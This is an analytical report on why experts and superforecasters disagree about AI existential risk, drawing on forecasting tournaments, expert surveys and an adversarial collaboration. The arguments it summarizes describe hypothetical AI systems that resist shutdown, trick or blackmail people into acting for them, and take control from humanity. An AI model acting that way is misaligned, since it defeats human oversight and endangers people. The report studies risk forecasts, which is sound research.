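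Finally, the wording may have inflated the numbers. In the previous section's experiment with college graduates, giving people examples of rare events greatly lowered their estimates of AI risk. When the organizers removed the rarest examples in follow-up work, several people chose the lowest number that remained, seemingly to mean "as unlikely as possible." An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect in the tournament because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but as of September 2024 the team hadn't tested it on either group. If the effect were weaker for superforecasters than for experts, part of the gap between their estimates could come from the question format.

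### The first 38 answers

People who use the forecasts need to decide which group to believe. Clancy treats the tournament as the best available source on the risk of biological catastrophe, and whether *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* finds that scientific progress does more good than harm depends heavily on which group's forecasts it uses. Karger recommends trying both sets of forecasts and being uncertain if the answer changes. Both groups could be wrong, and the true risk could also lie above or below both estimates.

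The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes the participants' track record. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasts had known outcomes. The organizers count 172 forecasts from 59 questions, apparently because many questions asked about several dates. Four of the known outcomes concerned AI capabilities, and the table shows the average probability that each group had given to what happened.

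| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The observed score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The observed score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The observed score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
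| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts did better on all four questions, giving each actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. The four results are not independent, because the same improvement in language models lies behind most or all of them, and someone who failed to foresee it would have missed several questions at once. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, therefore overstates the evidence. It is safer to treat the results as one or two surprises, which favor the experts by a factor of perhaps three to ten.

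Forecasts of AI training costs followed a similar pattern. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, while the median expert expected $65 million. Before the question closed, Karger thought both forecasts would prove too low, the superforecasters' by more.

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress, especially the experts. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The experts' median forecast was 60 times that amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. Perhaps the experts expected faster technological change in general, and did better on AI partly because it happened to be a technology that sped up.

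Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering questions in their own field had nearly identical scores. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to rule out chance. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

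Individual participants did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, but it did not beat the trend method. The simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Always predicting no change scores well on such questions, but it would miss an unprecedented event such as an AI catastrophe.

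The institute also sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so these results don't show that better forecasters are more or less worried about AI.

This was a weak test, though, because participants who were worried about AI had made similar short-run forecasts to those who weren't. Before the results came in, Karger compared the third of participants most concerned about AI with the third least concerned, and found few short-run questions on which their medians differed much. If two people make nearly the same forecasts for 2024, the events of that year can't show which of them is right about 2100. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris to expect unclear results for this reason.

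### Why faster progress does not settle the risk

A risk estimate depends at least on how likely powerful AI is to arrive by the deadline and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe if it does. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but the results so far are mostly evidence about the first judgment, so they don't establish that superforecasters also underestimated the danger.

Suppose a superforecaster thought in 2022 that powerful AI had a 40% chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it arrived, a 1% chance of causing extinction. The overall risk would be 0.4%, close to the actual median. If the superforecaster then raised the chance of powerful AI to 80% because of the gold medal and the test scores, the overall risk would double to 0.8%. Reaching the AI experts' 3% would also require raising the chance that powerful AI causes extinction from 1% to nearly 4%, and a good score on a mathematics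 test gives little direct reason to raise it.

After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or AI that transforms the world about as profoundly. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median was 1%. The same people had given 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. The AI experts went from 2% to 6%. The questions differ slightly, since the one about AGI covered extinction from any cause. Even assuming much faster progress than most of them probably expected, the superforecasters gave an estimate half as high as the AI experts had given without that assumption.

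So the surprises of the past few years should have pushed the superforecasters' estimates up, possibly by a lot in relative terms, but by their own account not to the experts' level. The rest of the disagreement seems to be about what powerful AI would do to the world. For example, the AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger suggests that the superforecasters may have expected people to adopt even very capable systems gradually and under regulation, an expectation that benchmarks can't test.

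A better reason to trust the superforecasters less is that some tournament teams discounted talk of advanced AI because earlier predictions had so often been too optimistic, and this time the experts who expected more progress were closer to the truth. The teams' reasoning was sensible in 2022, but anyone who dismissed the experts' views on risk for the same reason should now dismiss them less readily. How much less is hard to say, because someone can predict AI's capabilities well and still predict poorly how governments, companies and militaries will respond.

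The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped bring AI risk to public attention, will have affirmed that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so a yes would be further substantial evidence for the experts' views on AI progress.

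The direct forecasts of catastrophe will be much less help in judging which group is right. The AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 0.01%. If none happens, the experts will have given that outcome a 99.65% chance and the superforecasters 99.99%. Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right should then put the chance that the superforecasters were right at 50.1%.

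## Does disciplinary background explain the gap?

Disciplinary training probably doesn't explain much of the gap. Who chooses to work on catastrophe seems to matter more. Nobody has tested either idea on security researchers, so the evidence comes from AI researchers, forecasters and people in neighboring professions.

"Background" can mean what people were taught, which arguments they have heard, or what they were like before they chose a field. Training might matter because fields differ in what they accept as evidence. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt contrasts an engineering approach, which starts from problems that existing systems already have, with a philosophical one, which reasons about the limit of very advanced systems. Security research is mostly engineering in this sense. If training drives the estimates, new students in both fields should start with similar views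 and diverge as they study. People with the same training should also give fairly similar answers.

Estimates may also differ because researchers have encountered different arguments. A cryptographer could spend a whole career without reading the case that an AI system might resist being shut down. If this explains the gap, the estimates should change once researchers read and discuss the arguments they have missed.

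Another possible explanation is that people who already feared a catastrophe chose to work on preventing one. If so, new students in the two fields should disagree from their first day, and neither coursework nor debate should change their estimates much.

### Field's survey of AI experts

Researchers writing about the role of arguments most readily cite Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, plus about 100 doctoral students and some 20 LinkedIn contacts. About 10% (111 people) responded. Two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Very few were AI safety researchers, and most of those came through the Cambridge fellowship program that funded the survey. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only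 seven answered the main questions.

Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field reports no probabilities of catastrophe, so the results show who worries more but not how far apart their estimates are. The table gives average ratings for five of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
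| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field sees two outlooks in the answers. People who regard AI as a "controllable tool" tend to agree with the first three statements, want AGI sooner and know less about AI safety. People who regard it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to agree with the last two and want more caution. Field identified these outlooks from correlations between beliefs, so they are tendencies, and many respondents must hold a mixture. For example, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must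 have agreed with both. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% and has heard colleagues say 20% could reasonably agree with both, so we can infer little about anyone's estimate from the 78%.

Field also asked how well people knew certain AI safety concepts, including instrumental convergence. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it. The detailed results are less stark, because 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

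People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, meaning that about 5% of the variation in one answer goes with variation in the other. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.40. Some of the other differences look larger. For example, 15% of people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought we could always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

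### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

Field concludes that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the survey as showing that experts disagree partly because they have had different exposure to AI safety arguments. The survey can't show this, because people who are already worried may seek out the research. People could also pick up both the worry and the terminology from friends or colleagues who care about the subject.

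The seven safety researchers may account for much of the correlation. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, then by a rough calculation they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.16, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other respondents. They had chosen to work on AI safety, so a correlation that depends on them is at least as much evidence of selection as of the power of the arguments.

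People can also hold an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation, a central claim of instrumental convergence, although far fewer knew that term well. The three professional groups hardly differed on this statement, but they differed much more on whether people could simply turn the system off.

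The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts than the others, so a skeptic could argue, with about as much justification as Field, that people worry about AI because they don't know enough engineering.

One part of the survey could have tested cause and effect. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings, then asked for the ratings again. Three were warnings: a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, and one from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes very rapid AI progress. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article that mentions neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per reading, and each reading took less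 than five minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Field takes the lack of change in people's views as a sign that the two outlooks are robust. That fits poorly with the claim that skeptics are mostly unfamiliar with the arguments, since a good introduction should change the views of unfamiliar people most.

### People who have heard the arguments

Better evidence comes from skeptics who spent months with the arguments. Hadshar, who collected the reasons that teams gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament, reports that participants argued AI systems might act preemptively to prevent a shutdown, or might use up resources that people need to survive. Both are instrumental convergence arguments, although participants didn't use the term. The superforecasters could read and answer such arguments, and their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI still fell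 slightly.

In the later, more intensive study of concerned experts and skeptics, the skeptics spent a median of 80 hours, and both groups could summarize the other side's arguments well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the gap of roughly 20 percentage points between their forecasts of existential catastrophe narrowed by about 1 point.

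So unfamiliarity with the case for concern does not explain why these skeptics stayed skeptical. It is less clear how far this applies to security researchers. The organizers wanted people who disagreed, and anyone persuaded by the arguments on first hearing would probably have stopped being a skeptic by 2023. Security researchers who have never considered the arguments may include many people who would be persuaded that readily, so an 80-hour debate among committed opponents is a poor guide to how this group would react.

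### Specialists in the 2022 tournament

The tournament's AI specialists disagreed widely about the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. Apart from a couple of very low outliers, their estimates ran from about one in a thousand to near certainty. That range is almost a thousandfold, whereas their median was only eight times the superforecasters'. This suggests that technical training does not determine the estimates, because if it did, specialists in the same subject should roughly agree.

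The organizers classified the 80 experts as 32 in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, 9 in climate and 15 in existential risk generally. The 15 generalists agreed with one another more than the AI specialists did. They had almost no outliers, and their estimates for AI varied by a factor of ten to a hundred. The group is small, but the result is suggestive because people who study existential risk were trained in many disciplines and share mainly their choice of subject and, often, a social circle.

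Technical knowledge of AI doesn't seem necessary for a high estimate either. Members of the public who answered the tournament's question gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100, much closer to the AI specialists' 3% than to the superforecasters' median. The public's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked, so the 2% is a weak forecast. Still, it weakens the argument that the AI specialists must have reached 3% through special knowledge.

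### Four professions on one panel

The largest comparison of professions comes from a panel that answers forecasting questions about AI roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three surveys. The 339 experts who took part were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The organizers looked for people governments would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff at leading AI companies. They pay experts $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

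The four professions gave similar forecasts, with differences that Murphy and colleagues describe as small and rarely statistically significant. But individual experts disagreed a lot. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, while a quarter expected 9% or less and another quarter expected 30% or more.

Because participants gave ranges as well as single numbers, the researchers could compare this disagreement with each person's own uncertainty. They combined everyone's forecasts into one distribution and split its variance, a measure of spread, into two parts:

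total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

On the questions where the two could be separated, individual experts' uncertainty about the answer accounted for 49% of the variation, and disagreement between experts accounted for 51%.

Variation between people can come from differences between professions or among colleagues in the same profession. For the 2030 forecast about work hours, the standard deviation was 22 percentage points, which gives a total variance of about 484. Differences between people accounted for 47% of that. Even if the four professions had been far apart, with average forecasts of 12%, 16%, 20% and 24%, the variance between professions would be 20, or only 4% of the total variance and 9% of the variance between people. The real share is probably smaller.

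This is fairly strong evidence that being an economist rather than a computer scientist has little effect on how much AI progress someone expects. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because these surveys mostly asked about capabilities, investment and adoption, and professions that agree about how fast AI will improve may still disagree about what it will do to people. When the panel forecast AI-caused catastrophes in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute summarized the answers with one median for all experts and no breakdown by profession.

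The categories are also too broad to answer this question. "Computer scientists" includes both researchers who break into chatbots and researchers who study misaligned goals. The policy group includes staff of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks, as well as people from Brookings, a general policy institute, and AI Now, which mostly works on present-day harms. Two camps within each profession could disagree sharply even if the professions' averages were close.

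One of the panel's best-known questions is a particularly poor test of whether professions differ, because it asked people to predict how the average panelist would describe the speed of AI progress in 2030. An economist who expects to disagree with everyone else should still predict what everyone else will say, which makes answers from different professions more similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first obscured this when describing the result, and the institute corrected the description after readers objected.

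### Selection or training?

The case for selection is partly that training and arguments explain the gap poorly, and partly that concern often seems to come before either. The Harvard audience described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* was already very worried before the event began, so the speakers did not cause that worry.

People with particular commitments are also more likely to take part in studies of this kind. Of the experts invited to the standing panel, 14% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 28% of those who responded. The definition was deliberately broad and included anyone whose work focused on AI safety or global catastrophic risks. When Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight to match their share of the invited group, the overall results barely changed. This selection therefore doesn't seem to distort forecasts of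 AI progress much, but it could still distort forecasts of catastrophe, where the community's views are more distinctive.

Temperament could also affect people's estimates. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament results suggested that anxious people may start from a general sense that the world is dangerous. This would fit the correlation between people's estimates for different risks and the similar short-run forecasts of the most and least worried participants, but it is only a guess, since nobody measured the participants' personalities.

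Training could still influence security researchers' estimates. Their habit of asking for a working attack before believing in a vulnerability could easily lower their estimates of dangers that nobody can demonstrate yet. Economists and superforecasters don't have that training, so their answers can't show whether it matters.

### A study that could tell them apart

A better study would ask the same questions of researchers who publish at the main security conferences and researchers who publish alignment papers, and repeat them every year for perhaps five years. Each question would have to specify an event and a deadline, such as extinction caused by AI by 2100. The survey should also ask about a few dangers unrelated to AI, such as an asteroid impact, because a person who gives high numbers for everything probably does so for reasons that aren't specific to AI. The personality test the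 commenter suggested would be easy to add.

Doctoral students in their first weeks would be the most informative participants. If new security students gave a median estimate of 1% and new alignment students 20%, and neither median had changed four years later, selection into the two fields would explain nearly all of the gap. If both groups started at 5% and ended at 1% and 20% respectively, something during those years must have separated them.

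To find out whether that was due to the training or simply the arguments, the researchers could offer a short alignment course to a random half of the security authors, and a short course on practical attacks to a random half of the alignment authors. The courses should move people towards the other group if the arguments matter, but have little effect if changing someone's judgment takes years of practice. If answers varied as much as they did in Field's survey, the study would need only about 90 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a point on a five-point scale.

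AI safety fellowships offer another test, because they turn away many applicants who narrowly miss the cutoff. Applicants just above and just below it should be about equally worried when they apply. If those who got in were much more worried than those who didn't three years later, the likely reason would be the fellowship or the career it led to.

Any study would have to keep following people who change fields. A security researcher who becomes convinced that AI could end humanity may well leave for an alignment job, and the next survey will count that person as catastrophe-focused. Arguments could therefore change many minds while the average estimate in security stayed low, and anyone who only compared the two fields each year would mistakenly attribute the result to selection alone.

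## Does the time horizon explain the gap?

Timing explains part of the gap, but less than the headline numbers suggest. Many people who think AI is very unlikely to end humanity this century still expect it to do great harm eventually. Their risk estimates for the next thousand years are close to those of people who are alarmed now. But the two sides mostly have different harms in mind, and the skeptics expect a good share of theirs before 2100.

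The best evidence comes from Rosenberg and colleagues' 2023 study of concerned experts and skeptics. None of the participants were recruited for expertise in security, so the results apply to security-focused researchers only by analogy.

### How the collaboration worked

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. For the skeptical side, the organizers picked eleven people who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned side, they wanted eleven people likely to put the chance above 10%. They started with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder, then searched more widely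 among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Several of the concerned experts had good public forecasting records.

The skeptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Both groups then argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned expert 31.

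Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, strictly defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. One skeptic calculated that an economy small enough to meet this definition would imply the deaths of at least 85% of the population. The strict definition also affected the concerned side, where one expert went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive, at least for a while.

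Over the eight weeks, the concerned experts' median fell from 25% to 20% and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, so the gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points. (The one-point narrowing in the previous section is instead how much Rosenberg and colleagues expect their best short-run question to close the gap by 2030.) The two groups' final answers nearly overlapped, ranging from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned experts and from 0.0001% to 2% among the skeptics.

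Little of the change in estimates came from persuasion. Six concerned experts lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to the public and political reaction to AI that spring, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Some skeptics raised their estimates and others lowered them. One doubled a very low estimate only because most other people had given higher ones.

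Rosenberg and colleagues used the study to test four explanations of the disagreement: the groups misunderstood each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they had different worldviews. To check for misunderstanding, they asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' lists mostly matched. The main exception was that skeptics often named caution about an unknown danger as one of the best arguments for concern, while the concerned experts seldom did. Some participants still felt that the other side misunderstood them.

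Karger, who also worked on this study, told Rodriguez and Harris that the first two explanations had failed and that there was significant evidence for the other two. The third explanation is similar to the time horizon explanation.

### The same technology, four centuries apart

Both groups expected "powerful AI" by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The concerned experts gave this an 88% chance and the skeptics 90%. So the skeptics' low estimates of catastrophic risk did not come from doubts that powerful AI would arrive this century.

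The groups differed enormously about what would happen next. Participants gave the year by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, with as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned experts' median was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never". (Some participants did not think such a future would necessarily be bad.)

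The skeptics gave several reasons for expecting AI to outthink people by 2100 but take another 350 years to take charge. AI might master 95% of fields and still need people for many rare but important tasks, much as self-driving cars kept running into unusual situations. AI would need physical skill to control resources in the real world, and that skill might lag behind its reasoning. It might also run out of useful training data. And people might choose not to use it widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4% for the concerned experts.

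The concerned experts replied that an AI would not need robots, because it could pay, trick or blackmail people into acting for it, or work through computer systems. They also expected human-level AI to speed up AI research and far more capable systems to follow soon after. On that view, AI might learn to do the long tail of tasks within only a few years.

Participants also disagreed about how fast a hostile AI would act. One skeptic asked why a system that does not age would hurry to kill everyone within a human lifetime, when it could slowly sterilize the population instead. A moderator suggested two reasons for haste: the expansion of the universe puts some resources out of reach every year, and people who had built one powerful AI might build a rival. Another skeptic answered that an AI in a hurry for resources should leave Earth quickly, because nearly all of them are elsewhere. How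 a real system would behave remains unsettled, but a deadline of 2100 can lower an estimate even for someone who accepts that AI might eventually want people gone.

### How much a longer deadline helps

At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about a wider set of severe harms caused by AI. The set included extinction, a fall in population to below half its 2023 level, and a drop in human well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale in the median country, which scored about 5.7 at the time. The table compares the median estimates as the event gets broader and then as the deadline gets later.

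| Event | Concerned experts | Skeptics | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 19.9 |
| More than 60% of people killed within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the wider harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| Any of the wider harms by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

The last row is the strongest evidence for the time horizon explanation. People who differed by a factor of 167 about this century's existential risk gave similar answers about severe harm over the next thousand years. But the first and last rows differ in both the deadline and the event, so we can't tell from them how much of the change comes from timing.

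An even spread of risk over time can't explain the skeptics' low estimate. A 30% risk over 1,000 years leaves a 70% chance of escaping harm. If the danger were the same every year, the chance of escaping harm for the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 would be 0.7^(77/1000), or 97.3%. That leaves a risk of 2.7%, more than twenty times the skeptics' 0.12% for existential catastrophe.

The difference could arise because the skeptics expect most of the harm long after 2100, or because they think most of it would fall well short of existential catastrophe. Their answers for separate periods favor the second explanation. They gave the wider harms a 7.6% chance before 2100, nearly three times the 2.7% that an even spread over time would give, so they were not putting the danger off to the distant future. They gave 12% for the following century and 20% for the eight centuries after that. Per decade, that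 is about 1 percentage point before 2100, 1.2 points in the next century and 0.24 points later on. The concerned experts expected almost all the danger early, with 35% before 2100, 3% in the next century and 1% after that.

So for this century, the skeptics' estimate falls from 7.6% to 0.12% only because the event is narrower. In more detailed answers about the period before 2100, they gave 4% to people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a worldwide surveillance state, and 2.5% to AI doing so without anyone intending it. They gave 1% to the loss of half the population without extinction. Their medians for three kinds of AI-caused extinction added up to less than 0.1%. The concerned experts gave 12% to an AI deliberately causing extinction and another 3% to an AI doing so by accident. The two groups' totals over a thousand years are similar, but they may partly reflect different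 fears, misery for the skeptics and extinction for the concerned experts.

How much timing matters also depends on how one measures the gap. Broadening the event cuts the ratio between the two groups' estimates from 167 to 4.6, while extending the deadline by nine centuries cuts it only from 4.6 to 1.3. In percentage points, broadening the event widens the gap, and only the later deadline narrows it. The ratio seems more useful here because the question is why one group puts existential catastrophe near zero, and the difference between 0.12% and 1% is tiny in percentage points. But someone who mainly cares about the chance of any severe harm could reasonably attribute most of the gap to timing.

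Participants didn't forecast existential catastrophe alone over the full thousand years, which would have been the most useful comparison. If the skeptics thought existential catastrophe made up the same small share of the wider harms in every century, their 30% would imply an existential risk of about 0.5%, still far below the concerned experts' estimate for this century alone. If they thought a quarter of the later harms would be existential, the figure would be about 6% to 8%, and timing would explain much more of the gap. Some may have held the second view. One skeptic said that his view of existential risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

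Longer deadlines can also make estimates converge because no probability can exceed 100%. Constant annual risks of 0.5% and 0.05% give total risks of 32% and 4% over 77 years, which differ by a factor of about eight. Over 1,000 years, the totals are 99% and 39%, which differ by a factor of only 2.5. This is not the main reason the groups converged here, since the concerned experts' estimate stopped at 40%, well below 100%. They seem to have thought that the danger would mostly pass if humanity got through the transition to powerful AI.

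All these figures are rough. Most evidence about people's forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within two years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting over a thousand years. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, although their median for the whole thousand years implies 30%. Medians of separate questions needn't add up, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on small differences. The contrast between 2045 and 2450 is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were off by a lot.

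### Slow change, other species and long arguments

The two groups also disagreed about how to think about an unprecedented event. The skeptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes. People keep using old technology long after something better appears, and new inventions take years to spread. The concerned experts tended to start from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. At least one concerned expert lowered their estimate, from 22.9% to 17.5%, after finding that the history of humans and other human species was less bleak than expected.

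They also disagreed about arguments with many steps. Skeptics often listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities. Five steps at 50% each give about a 3% chance of extinction. Some concerned experts instead listed the things that would have to go right, and the same numbers give about a 3% chance of survival. The answer therefore depends on which outcome someone treats as the default. Multiplying also gives the wrong result if the steps have a common cause. An AI far more capable than people might make every step towards extinction likely, and good early safety work might make every step towards survival likely.

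This disagreement reflected a difference in how far the groups trusted theory. One skeptic pointed to earlier predictions of disaster, including the population bomb and the Y2K bug, and suspected that neat theories about AI would also fail in a complicated world. The concerned experts thought such comparisons were of little use if AI changed the world as much as they expected. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would soon die out, while the concerned experts thought it was that people would survive alongside something smarter than they are.

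The skeptics gave lower odds than the concerned experts to both very good and very bad futures, which fits their general belief in slow change. The concerned experts gave a 38% chance to a future in 2100 with widely used powerful AI and very high well-being, while the skeptics gave it 13.5%. The skeptics gave more weight to a middling future, at 25.5% compared with the concerned experts' 10%.

This also complicates the time horizon explanation. A person who thinks the world changes slowly will give late dates for AI's dominance and will also doubt that it could suddenly wipe people out. The same outlook would then cause both the late dates and the low risk estimates, so changing someone's dates might not change their risk estimate much. Rosenberg and colleagues don't know where the difference in outlook comes from. They suggest training, social incentives and personality as possible causes.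 They also noticed that the skeptics were better at meeting deadlines and answering email, but this is weak evidence that personality explains the difference.

### Timelines in 2026

If superforecasters gave lower risk estimates than experts mainly because they expected AI to progress more slowly, that reason should have weakened by now. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025. By the spring of 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts did.

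The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer figures from the eighth survey of its standing panel, conducted in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

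The panel hadn't answered the question about AGI dates before, so we can't tell how much anyone's date moved. The only repeated question was about AI's impact by 2040, rated on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, while the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap. Most individuals moved by less than a level, so the superforecasters, who had started out more cautious, shifted modestly.

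Superforecasters also expected slightly faster progress on software than the experts did. They thought that by 2028 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, while the experts said 2030. The median forecast for the end of the year was about three and a half hours, and Anthropic's Mythos model had passed three hours before the survey closed.

The skeptics should probably raise their estimates of catastrophe in response, but earlier arrival alone doesn't justify a large increase. The skeptics of 2023 already gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100, so becoming certain of its arrival would raise their overall risk estimate by only about a ninth. An earlier date also means more years of exposure. If a skeptic now expects powerful AI in 2050 instead of 2080, and each year with such AI carries the same small risk, the exposure before 2100 rises from 20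 years to 50, and an estimate of 0.12% becomes 0.3%.

The delay skeptics expect between powerful AI and AI's dominance matters much more than when powerful AI arrives. If powerful AI comes thirty years earlier than they expect and the delay stays the same, their median date for dominance moves only from 2450 to 2420. A skeptic would have to expect a shorter delay to move towards the concerned experts' view. Some reasons for expecting a long delay look weaker than they did in 2023, especially the idea that AI would soon stop improving for lack of data or a fundamental breakthrough. Other reasons, such as slow adoption, the difficulty of robotics and political decisions to hold back, depend much less on how well AI does at software.

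A small pilot study gives more direct evidence. It was run by METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute (METR, 2025). Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029, so that six years' worth of earlier progress would fit into two. The experts gave 20% and the superforecasters 8%. When they assumed that AI already beat human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Evidence of such capabilities would therefore bring the two groups close together on the speed of progress.

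The two groups still disagreed about the consequences. The pilot also covered four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When participants assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the gap remained. The superforecasters cited physical and technical limits and expected people to intervene. The exact medians mean little because there were only 18 participants, whose estimates sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. But the pattern matches the tournament, where superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction even when they assumed AGI by 2070.

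One skeptic in the 2023 collaboration found a different argument for raising a low estimate now. The skeptic, who had started at 0.000001%, suggested on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance the next seven years would change that number, almost certainly upwards. A coherent forecast should equal the average of the forecasts one expects to make later, so the estimate of someone who expects to raise it and hardly ever lower it is already too low. The skeptic raised the estimate tenfold, and by the end had raised it a hundredfold in total, to 0.0001%. Anyone who expects the next few years of AI progress to be alarming has the same reason to raise their estimate now, though even a hundredfold increase can leave it very small.

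### What this means for security researchers

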